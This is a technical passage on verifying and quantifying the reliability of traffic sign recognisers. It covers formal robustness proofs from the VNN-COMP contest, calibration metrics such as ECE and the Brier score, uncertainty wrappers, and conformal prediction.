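Engineers can prove much more about everyday changes to an image if they describe each change by the physical quantity that varies, such as brightness. For example, they can put a layer in front of the network that adds the same amount b to every pixel, and verify the extended network for every b between −0.1 and 0.1. The verification tool then has one input range to split instead of 6,912, one for each number in a 48-by-48-pixel colour image. The same method works for blur if the input sets how much of a blurred copy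 is blended into the image.

Rotation is harder, because a pixel's value changes irregularly as the edges of the sign move across it. A tool can calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of angles and then verify every image between these limits. Most of those images do not correspond to any rotation, so the range of angles has to be small to keep the set of images from growing too large.

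MetaRoom, a benchmark in the contest, applies this method to very small camera movements around indoor objects, such as turning the camera by up to 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering a single degree this way would take 2,000 proofs per image. In 2026 the best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six, although some of the counterexamples may be images that no real camera movement would produce.

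Smoothing also works for physical settings, such as brightness, if engineers randomise the setting instead of the pixels. Brightening an image by b₁ and then by b₂ is the same as brightening it by b₁ + b₂, so the formula for R also applies to the brightness shift b. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers every brightness shift of up to 0.23, or 59 levels. The earlier certificate, which uses pixel noise, covers a shift of less than two levels for a 48-by-48-pixel image. Brightness shifts add exactly only until pixels reach pure black or white, so the guarantee does not cover a sign washed out by the sun.

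Similarly, two Gaussian blurs in succession equal one blur whose variance is the sum of the two, apart from effects at the image's edges. Variance cannot be negative, so the variance of the random blur has to follow a one-sided distribution. If that distribution is exponential with a mean of 1 square pixel, p = 0.99 certifies any extra blur with a variance of up to ln 50, or about 3.9 square pixels, which is a standard deviation of about two pixels. Two successive rotations do not combine exactly, because the software has to estimate new pixel values each time. A certificate for rotation therefore also needs a limit on this estimation error.

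### Traffic signs in the verification contest

The organisers of VNN-COMP give every tool the same networks, sets of changes and time limits, on hardware of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The contest began in 2020 but had no traffic sign benchmark until 2023. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) explain that accurate sign classifiers need convolutional layers, which increase the number of parameters. They knew of only one earlier verification paper on GTSRB, and it used parts of the dataset and small networks without such layers.

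Eraşcu and Postovan contributed three binarised networks trained on GTSRB. Nearly all the networks' parameters are +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy in a vehicle. Kaulen and colleagues list the sizes and accuracies of the three networks.

| Image size in pixels | Parameters | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 1.78 million | 96.45% |
| 48 by 48 | 0.91 million | 95.28% |
| 30 by 30 | 1.01 million | 81.54% |

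For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan chose three test images at random and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the scale of 0 to 255. This gave 45 cases, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

In 2026, no tool proved any case robust. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases and left nine undecided. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, found 22 counterexamples, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, found one. The other tools solved no cases.

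Binarised units are difficult for both parts of a verification tool. Their output jumps between −1 and +1, so an interval that includes zero widens to the full range, and the gradient gives an attack almost no direction. Even so, the networks account for most of the result, because a counterexample is a real error. Eighteen of the 45 cases allow changes of 3 or less, and α,β-CROWN left only nine of the 45 undecided. At least nine of those 18 cases must therefore have a counterexample with changes that a person would hardly notice.

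The contest also included a much easier benchmark, named after a Chinese dataset for traffic sign detection. Only two input numbers vary in each case, compared with 2,700 to 12,288 in the binarised networks. Four tools solved all 39 cases, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

### Limits of proofs and the researchers' replies

The contest results partly address the common criticism that modern networks are too large to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track and proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those 18 allow only a single pixel to change. The type of network also matters. The contest's vision transformers, a type common in current vision-language models, have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. A full proof for a model like CLIP, which led the comparison on TS-1M, therefore seems a long way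 off.

Verification researchers also train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe new networks of this kind for CIFAR-10. The table shows the more accurate network for each limit on how much pixel values can change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Limit on change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
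| 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Certified accuracy counts only images with a proof, so it is a lower bound on robustness, unlike accuracy under attack. But at a limit of 8, the certified network's ordinary accuracy is also 36 points below that of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, which would be an extreme loss for a sign recogniser. The proofs also take a lot of computation. Across six such networks and 60,000 cases, α,β-CROWN used about 35 days of computing time on cases it never decided.

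Another objection is that some input sets are hard to define. Limits on pixel values and single physical settings are easy to write down, but no simple formula describes mud on a sign or rain on a lens. Some researchers instead define the set with a second network that generates images from a few settings, and the tool verifies both networks together. In one contest benchmark, a generator distorts handwritten digits, and the best tools solved all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs. In another, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the best tools solved 20 of 21 cases, eight of them with proofs. VNN-LIB 2.0, the contest's new specification language, also allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one property. A generator for rain would make such a proof possible for traffic signs, but the proof would cover only the kinds of rain the generator can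 produce.

A correct proof can create false confidence if it covers the wrong set of image changes. A certificate for changes of up to 8 in every pixel value does not cover a sticker or a five-degree rotation. It also usually starts from a cropped image, so it leaves out the detector's errors. The most convincing response to this problem is to use formal methods as a complement to statistical testing, as ISO/IEC presents them. Engineers could prove stability for brightness shifts, where the mathematical set closely matches the physical change, and test robustness to rain with photographs taken in real rain.

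## Testing whether stated confidence matches the error rate

A robustness score or a certificate describes how a model handles changes to test images. On the road, the car also needs an estimate of how likely the model is to misread the sign in front of it. The model's stated confidence, a softmax percentage, may not match its error rate, so engineers compare that percentage with how often the model is correct on many labelled images.

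### Uncertainty in the image and in the model

If a van hides the left half of a speed limit sign, the visible 0 fits a limit of 30, 50 or 80. This uncertainty lies in the image and is called aleatoric. More training images of the same kind do not reduce it, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that extra information can. For example, the next frame may show the whole sign. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, for instance because it was trained on too few examples of a rare sign. More training images should reduce it.

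A common formula separates the two by comparing several networks trained for the same task. It uses the entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 when one class gets 100% and 1 bit when two classes get 50% each. For M networks with answers p₁ to p_M and the average answer p̄,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement between networks}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

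The table applies the formula to two networks that have to choose between a 30 and an 80 limit.

| Answers | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks give each limit 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One gives "30" 100%, the other gives "80" 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

In practice the two numbers rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They had more success with two unrelated measures, softmax confidence and an image's distance from the training data, whose correlation was only 0.15.

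Measuring the two kinds separately is hard partly because researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025) discusses a case like the second row of the table, where epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining explanations, because there are only two. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no definition can equate epistemic uncertainty with both the disagreement term and the part that vanishes with more training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to describe.

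Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided part of the problem by constructing 13 tabular datasets for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. Most of the 17 methods they tested tracked the spread among plausible models but missed errors that the model makes consistently. For example, if five networks all mistake a worn 80 for a 30, they agree perfectly, so the formula finds almost no epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can still test the total uncertainty by comparing it with the model's errors. A requirement that treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently also needs evidence that the estimates separate them.

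### How a network produces the estimate

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, but it tends to be too high. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) attribute this to the training labels, which give the correct class 100% and every other class zero. Training therefore pushes confidence towards 100%, even for ambiguous images.

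Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all class scores by the same number T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With the scores 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence in "speed limit 30" from 84.4% to 62.9% without changing the answer. Engineers choose the T that fits best on labelled images they kept out of training.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. The system averages their percentages, so confidence falls when the networks disagree. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the network is in use, and the system averages the answers from several passes.

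Evidential networks output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class instead of a score. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class percentages. In the usual version,

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

where u is the uncertainty due to missing evidence. With three classes and evidence of 10, 10 and 0, the first two classes get 48% each and u is 13%, as might suit a sign that looks like both. With no evidence at all, every class gets 33% and u is 100%.

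| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | None |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | Labelled images kept out of training |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Memory for five networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes | 1 | 20 | Dropout layers in the network |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | A special training objective |

Processing three signs per frame at 25 frames per second takes 75 passes per second with softmax, 375 with the ensemble and 1,500 with dropout. Fewer dropout passes may be enough. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), the benefit of adding passes levelled off after 20 to 30. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) used two passes and found that using up to 20 did not improve calibration. Switching off more units improved calibration in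 that paper but made the model less accurate.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

$$P(\text{output correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A sign classifier should be right about 80% of the signs it reads with 80% confidence. To check this, engineers sort the test outputs into confidence ranges, called bins, and calculate the average confidence and the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

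Suppose a sign classifier produces 1,000 outputs that fall into two bins.

| Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 400 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Both points lie below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs n_b in each bin b:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b| = 0.6 \cdot 0.03 + 0.4 \cdot 0.10 = 0.058$$

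A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence scores are useless. The classifier gets 850 of the 1,000 signs right. If it stated 85% confidence for every image, its ECE would be zero, but the car could not use that number to identify which classifications were more likely to be wrong.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score exposes such a model. Let cᵢ be the stated confidence of output i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the mean squared difference, so lower is better, and it splits into three parts:

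$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2 = \text{variance} - \text{resolution} + \text{unreliability}$$

Variance depends only on the overall accuracy a and equals a(1 − a). Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy, so it is high when the confidence separates easy images from hard ones. Unreliability is the calibration error with squared gaps. The split is exact when all outputs in a bin have the same confidence. For the classifier above,

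- variance = 0.85 · 0.15 = 0.1275
- resolution = 0.6 · (0.95 − 0.85)² + 0.4 · (0.70 − 0.85)² = 0.0150
- unreliability = 0.6 · 0.03² + 0.4 · 0.10² = 0.0045

The Brier score is therefore 0.1170. Stating 85% every time gives a worse score of 0.1275, because the resolution is zero. Another version of the score compares the percentages stated for all classes with the true label.

The log score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The two scores differ mainly in the penalty for confident errors. A wrong output at 98% confidence adds 0.96 to the Brier sum and 3.9 to the log sum. At 99.99%, the figures are 1.00 and 9.2, and the log penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. *Tailored Uncertainty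 Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) calls the log score a hybrid because it reflects the quality of both the model's answers and its uncertainty.

The table compares the classifier with two alternatives that give the same answers but state different confidences.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 80% (original) | 0.058 | 0.1170 | 0.384 |
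| 85% for every image | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.423 |
| 95% and 70% (corrected) | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.363 |

An uncertainty estimate can have a good Brier score and still be dangerous, as a test with traffic signs shows. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used series of ten GTSRB images of the same sign, with simulated rain, dirt, blur and other defects. A majority vote over the frames seen so far was wrong in 5.57% of cases. The researchers then tried several ways of combining the single-frame uncertainties into one.

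| Combined uncertainty | Brier score | Unreliability | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all frames | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest of all frames | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Highest of all frames | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | Less than 0.000001 |

Multiplying the uncertainties of individual frames treats the frames as independent, although the same dirt may spoil all of them. The product has a better Brier score than the highest single-frame uncertainty, but almost all of its unreliability is overconfidence. Using the highest uncertainty is much safer, although a car that treats too many sign readings as unreliable is of little use. An uncertainty wrapper, a separate statistical model around the network, had the best Brier score, 0.0356, and no measured overconfidence.

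### Rejecting the least certain outputs

Engineers can test directly whether stated confidences are useful by discarding the least certain outputs and measuring the error rate among the rest. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate, the risk, against the share of outputs kept, the coverage. ("Coverage" has a different meaning for sets of candidate answers.) In the example, the risk is 15% with all outputs and 5% with the most confident 60%. If the classifier stated 85% every time, any selection would be random and the risk would stay at 15%. The area under the curve, where lower is better, is about 0.07 for the original classifier and 0.15 for the constant one. Correcting the confidences to 95% and 70% does not change the curve, because the outputs keep the same order.

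In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues count both errors and correct answers as shares of all inputs. In their example, if the car acts only on outputs above 90% confidence, it acts on a wrong output for 3% of inputs (the remaining error rate) and a correct one for 57% (the remaining accuracy rate). The two rates need to be read together because a system that rejects every output has no remaining errors but also no remaining correct answers.

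As a fault detector, the same threshold catches 120 of the 150 errors, or 80%, but also rejects 280 correct readings. Aravantinos and Schlicht, who use fault detection to connect uncertainty to safety engineering, want engineers to define the faults first, because some errors matter more than others. Rejecting a doubtful speed limit may only leave the old limit on the display, but rejecting a doubtful stop sign is dangerous if the rest of the car treats "no output" as "no sign".

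### Faults of the binned calibration error

Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a model reads 500 signs with 92% confidence and gets all of them right, and another 500 with 98% confidence and gets 90% right. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. Narrower bins that separate the two groups give an ECE of 0.08. Evaluators are free to choose the number of bins. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses ten, while *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a benchmark of models that monitor drivers' eyes, uses 15.

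Very narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few outputs. With 100 independent outputs per bin, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model at 95% confidence would differ from 95% by about 1.7 points on average, just by chance. Its measured ECE would be about 0.017 instead of zero.

The ECE also makes accurate models look better calibrated than they are. A sign classifier that is right 99.5% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.005, even though it is certain of every wrong answer and its log score would be infinite. The average can also hide poor calibration on a single class. If stop signs make up 2% of the test images and the model is overconfident by 20 points on them, they add just 0.004 to the ECE.

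Researchers have proposed a repair for most of these faults:

- Bins with equal numbers of outputs are narrower where most outputs lie, which for a good classifier is close to 100%.
- The maximum calibration error reports only the largest gap, 0.10 in the two-bin example, but a small bin can determine it by chance.
- The marginal calibration error, which *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes, checks the percentages of all classes and not just the winning one.
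- Adversarial group calibration, a stricter test in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), requires calibration on subsets of the data too.
- The Brier score needs no bins, and *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports it alongside the binned error for this reason.

None of these shows whether the car can rely on a particular threshold. If the car acts on a sign without further checks whenever the confidence is at least 99%, it makes more sense to count the errors among those outputs. If there are no errors on 459 different signs, the formula for error-free tests gives an error rate of at most 1%, at 99% statistical confidence.

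### Which method does best

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes deep ensembles as a gold standard, and older evidence from traffic signs supports this. Henne and colleagues compared methods by remaining errors and remaining accuracy on GTSRB, using a six-layer network. Ensembles did best, followed by a network trained to output its own confidence. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than plain softmax. Evidential training was at first too unstable to produce a result, but a second benchmark solved this problem.

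Ensembles do not always deserve their reputation for good calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an ensemble of ten networks gave ranges that contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. Monte Carlo dropout was well calibrated, if somewhat conservative, and took a tenth as much training. The task was to predict how a bumper beam deforms, with only two design variables, so the ten networks may have been too similar. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* (2025) compared four methods for detectors on six datasets with eight metrics, and the simplest performed best.

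Which method looks best can also depend on the metric. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 methods on ImageNet. Most ranked wrong answers below right ones about as well as plain softmax, scoring within 0.014 of it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Temperature scaling ranked the answers no better than softmax but had a much lower calibration error. Evidential networks ranked them considerably better but were less accurate, so they lost their advantage when the metric was accuracy on the answers left after rejection.

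Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the ranking of the methods changed substantially in nine of 13 tasks. A carmaker therefore has good reason to start with temperature scaling, which takes little computation, and to use an ensemble only if it does better on the carmaker's own images of signs.

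### Detectors and the position of the sign

A detector can get an object's class or position wrong, so engineers first have to decide which boxes count as correct. They usually measure the overlap with the true box as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box typically counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. Detection calibration error compares the stated confidence with the share of boxes that are correct. It can also bin the boxes by size and position.

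Localisation-aware calibration error multiplies the share of boxes that are correct by the average IoU of the correct boxes, then compares the result with the stated confidence. Suppose a detector reports 100 stop signs with 80% confidence, 80 of the boxes are correct, and their average IoU is 0.75. The detection calibration error is zero because the confidence matches the share of correct boxes, but the localisation-aware error is 0.80 − 0.80 · 0.75 = 0.20.

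One objection is that the product no longer has a clear meaning. A value of 0.60 could mean a 60% chance of a perfectly placed box, or a sign that is certainly there but has a badly placed box, and the car should react differently to the two. IoU also penalises distant signs, whose boxes are smaller. A sideways error of 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90 for a box of 100 by 100 pixels but only 0.60 for one of 20 by 20.

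Both measures can also make a poor detector look good. They cover only the boxes that the detector reports, so a detector that misses nine signs in ten can still be perfectly calibrated. Many detectors also produce many boxes with almost no confidence, which lower the average error. If ten boxes have a gap of 20 points and another 90 state 1% and are all wrong, the error is only 0.029. Engineers can change the result just by moving the confidence threshold below which they discard boxes. Henne and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no such threshold, called probabilistic detection quality. It combines the probability given to the true class with a measure of how well the stated spatial probabilities match the object's pixels.

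It is clearer to test position separately. The detector states a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and engineers check whether, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) draws a separate calibration plot for each coordinate of the box. The expected normalised calibration error condenses this into one number by comparing, in each of B bins, the stated σ with the actual root-mean-square error (RMSE):

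$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|\sigma_b - \text{RMSE}_b|}{\sigma_b}$$

The detector in *Robust Monocular Localization in Sparse HD Maps Leveraging Multi-Task Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) had an error of 11.5% on this measure, which the paper calls reasonable.

Even a moderate error in the stated uncertainty matters near a safety limit, such as the 1.2 metres that Paterson and colleagues allow for the position of a stop sign. If the detector's stated standard deviation is 0.5 metres and its position errors follow a normal distribution, 1.6% of them should exceed this limit. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 metres, which gives an ENCE of 20%, 4.6% of the errors exceed the limit, nearly three times as many.

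Temperature scaling works here too, by dividing the stated variance σ² by a number T. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detectors, includes a baseline with a separate T for each box parameter. Each T is the same at every distance, so this baseline cannot correct a detector that is overconfident at 80 metres and too cautious at 10. Another baseline in the paper therefore makes the uncertainty a linear function of the distance to the object.

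## Upper bounds on the chance of error

A calibrated confidence gives a best estimate of the chance of error, but for a particular kind of situation that estimate can easily be too low. Suppose a sign recogniser makes no errors on 200 test images taken through a dirty lens. The best estimate of its error rate in that condition is then 0%, which is implausibly low. A safety argument needs an upper bound that the true error rate is very unlikely to exceed.

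*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) defines certainty as a lower bound, at a stated confidence, on the probability that an output is correct. Uncertainty is 100% minus that bound, which makes it an upper bound on the chance of error at the same confidence. An output with an uncertainty of 100% may therefore still be correct, but nobody knows whether it is.

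The bound should also fit the car's current situation. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, argue that existing bounds for classifiers typically cover only the average error over all inputs, while a safe controller needs a bound for the current input. They derive such bounds for a classifier that compares each input with stored examples, not for a neural network. For neural networks, engineers can use an uncertainty wrapper, which gives a bound for each group of similar situations, or conformal prediction, which gives a set of candidate answers.

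### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019), from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, introduced the uncertainty wrapper with traffic sign recognition as their example. Engineers need only the network's outputs to build this separate statistical model, so they can wrap a recogniser bought from a supplier. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the main steps:

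1. Engineers list quality factors, such as rain or a dirty lens, and decide how the car will measure each one. It could use a rain sensor or a second network that detects rain in the image.
2. They run the recogniser on labelled images and record the quality factors and whether each output is correct. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes/no splits that separates situations with many errors from situations with few. The final groups are the leaves.
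3. They sort fresh labelled images, the calibration data, into the leaves and calculate a binomial upper bound on the error rate in each.
4. On the road, the car measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and attaches its bound to the recogniser's output.

The calibration data must be fresh because the algorithm chose the splits to fit the first set of images, so some leaves will have few errors in that set partly by luck. The table shows an invented tree with three leaves and a confidence of 99.9%.

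| Leaf | Calibration images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clean lens | 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.74% |
| Dry, dirty lens | 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| Rain | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.8% |

If the true error rate in the first leaf were 0.74%, 2,000 images would contain about 15 errors on average, and the probability of four or fewer would be only 0.1%. The second leaf has a much higher bound, even though it had no observed errors, because 200 images are too few to establish a lower one at this confidence.

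The 99.9% confidence level applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight successive splits has up to 256 leaves, and the chance that at least one of their bounds is too low can reach about 23%. Engineers who want 99.9% confidence in the whole tree need a higher level for each leaf, which raises the bounds or requires more images.

Sharp boundaries between leaves are another weakness. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, which can move the image to another leaf and change the bound abruptly. They tried five kinds of softer tree on simulated street scenes. All five smoothed the transitions, but they were harder to interpret and took more computation, and some parts of the Brier score improved while others got worse. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising. For a safety case, the simple tree has the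 advantage that an expert can read and question every split.

### Checking the scope

The bounds hold only in environments that the calibration data represent, so the wrapper includes a separate scope check. For example, a car with a recogniser built for German signs can check by GPS whether it is in Germany. If the chance of being outside the scope is at most 0.5% and the bound in the leaf is 0.74%, the total chance of error is at most 1.24%, even if every output outside the scope is wrong.

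*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel, illustrates how the upper bound on uncertainty can differ between situations even when the network gives the same output, "speed limit 50". The bound is 0.2% in one situation, 1.7% in another and 100% in the third, where the car has presumably left the intended area. The poster gives 99.99% as an example of the confidence level for these bounds.

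GPS cannot detect every departure from the scope. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a check that measures how far a batch of images differs from the training data and converts this distance into an uncertainty. The uncertainty was at most 0.112 for ten batches of traffic signs from GTSRB and at least 0.88 for ten batches of house numbers. House numbers are an easy test, however. The developers also fitted the method to batches of 50 images, and 50 frames of one stop sign would differ from a varied training set even though they are within the scope.

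### Combining frames of the same sign

A car sees each sign in many frames, which should help it recognise the sign but makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. The product, the lowest value and the highest value of the single-frame uncertainties u₀ to uₙ are the three simple rules from the 2023 time-series study by Groß and colleagues, who call them naive, opportune and worst-case:

$$u_{\text{naive}} = \prod_{i=0}^{n} u_i, \qquad u_{\text{opportune}} = \min_i u_i, \qquad u_{\text{worst-case}} = \max_i u_i$$

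If three frames have uncertainties of 5%, 10% and 20%, the naive rule multiplies them to get 0.1%, the opportune rule takes the lowest, 5%, and the worst-case rule takes the highest, 20%. The naive rule is wrong because the frames are not independent. The opportune rule tends to select the frame whose uncertainty is most badly underestimated. Under the worst-case rule, one poor frame gives a long series high uncertainty even if all the other frames are good.

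Groß and colleagues therefore gave the wrapper's decision tree four more factors, which describe the series so far. Suppose a recogniser reads five frames as 30, 30, 80, 30 and 30, with uncertainties of 10%, 10%, 30%, 5% and 5%. The majority answer is 30.

| Factor | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of frames that agree with the majority answer | 4 of 5, or 0.8 |
| Number of frames so far | 5 |
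| Number of different answers | 2 |
| Sum of the certainties of the agreeing frames | 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 3.70 |

The researchers tested this on the 1,307 image series in GTSRB's training set, each showing one physical sign. They used 522 series for training and 392 each for calibration and testing. They added nine simulated deficits to the images: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For calibration and testing, they drew realistic combinations from 2.7 million settings based on German weather records and street locations. They made 28 versions of each series and took ten consecutive frames from each version.

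| Answer and uncertainty | Error rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame, ordinary wrapper | 7.89% | 0.0661 |
| Majority vote, uncertainty of the latest frame | 5.57% | 0.0498 |
| Majority vote, opportune rule (best of the three) | 5.57% | 0.0481 |
| Majority vote, wrapper with the four factors | 5.57% | 0.0356 |

By the tenth frame, the majority vote was wrong in only 3.69% of cases. Part of this improvement comes from the sign getting larger in the image as the car approaches. Using just two of the new wrapper's four factors, the share of agreeing frames and the sum of certainties, gave the same Brier score as using all four.

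The new wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and applied to 65.9% of cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases. But the 0.72% bound assumes that the calibration images are independent, although they show only 392 physical signs. If each sign counted as one case, even a flawless result on all 392 would give an upper bound of 1.7%. The proper bound probably lies between those obtained by counting images and by counting signs, because the 28 versions of each sign have different weather but share the same lettering, damage and background.

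The test found no overconfidence on signs that were not used for calibration, which supports the bound. However, the test used the same simulated weather as the calibration and assumed that the car always knows which frames show the same sign. If the tracker confuses two neighbouring signs, the majority vote may combine answers about both.

Fraunhofer IESE has since applied wrappers in other fields. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses one for flow cytometry, a method of analysing cells. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports a project with the automotive engineering firm IAV. The method may also influence standards. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, a 30-month project funded by the German economics ministry contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a technical specification on uncertainty in AI systems.

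### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, engineers first choose a permitted error rate α. The method then returns a set of candidate answers for each input, with enough candidates that the set contains the true answer in at least 1 − α of cases on average. This share of cases is called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard procedure.

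Engineers take n labelled images that the network has not seen in training. For each image they calculate a score, which is one minus the softmax value pᵧ of the true class:

$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The score is close to 0 if the network is confident in the right answer and close to 1 if it is confident in a wrong one. The threshold q̂ is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every class whose softmax value is at least 1 − q̂:

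$$C(x) = \{\, y : p_y(x) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

With n = 999 calibration images and α = 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration score is therefore 990 in 1,000. Ties can only increase the coverage, and without them it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 99.1%.

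This argument holds even if the network is poor. If the softmax values were random, the sets would still contain the true class 99% of the time, but they would have to include nearly every sign type.

### What a car can do with a set

Suppose the 990th smallest score is 0.94. Every class with a softmax value of at least 6% then enters the set.

| Sign type | Clean sign | Dirty sign |
|---|---|---|
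| Speed limit 30 | 98% | 52% |
| Speed limit 80 | 1% | 31% |
| Speed limit 50 | 0.5% | 12% |
| Speed limit 60 | 0.2% | 3% |
| All others | 0.3% | 2% |
| Resulting set | {30} | {30, 50, 80} |

For the dirty sign, the car could choose the lowest limit in the set. This resembles a design by Groß, Adler and colleagues for vehicles that follow each other closely. To calculate a safe gap, the following vehicle must estimate how much grip the vehicle ahead has, because more grip allows harder braking. It selects a value high enough that the chance of underestimating the grip is acceptably low. In a simpler design, the vehicle assumes the worst case whenever its estimate is too uncertain.

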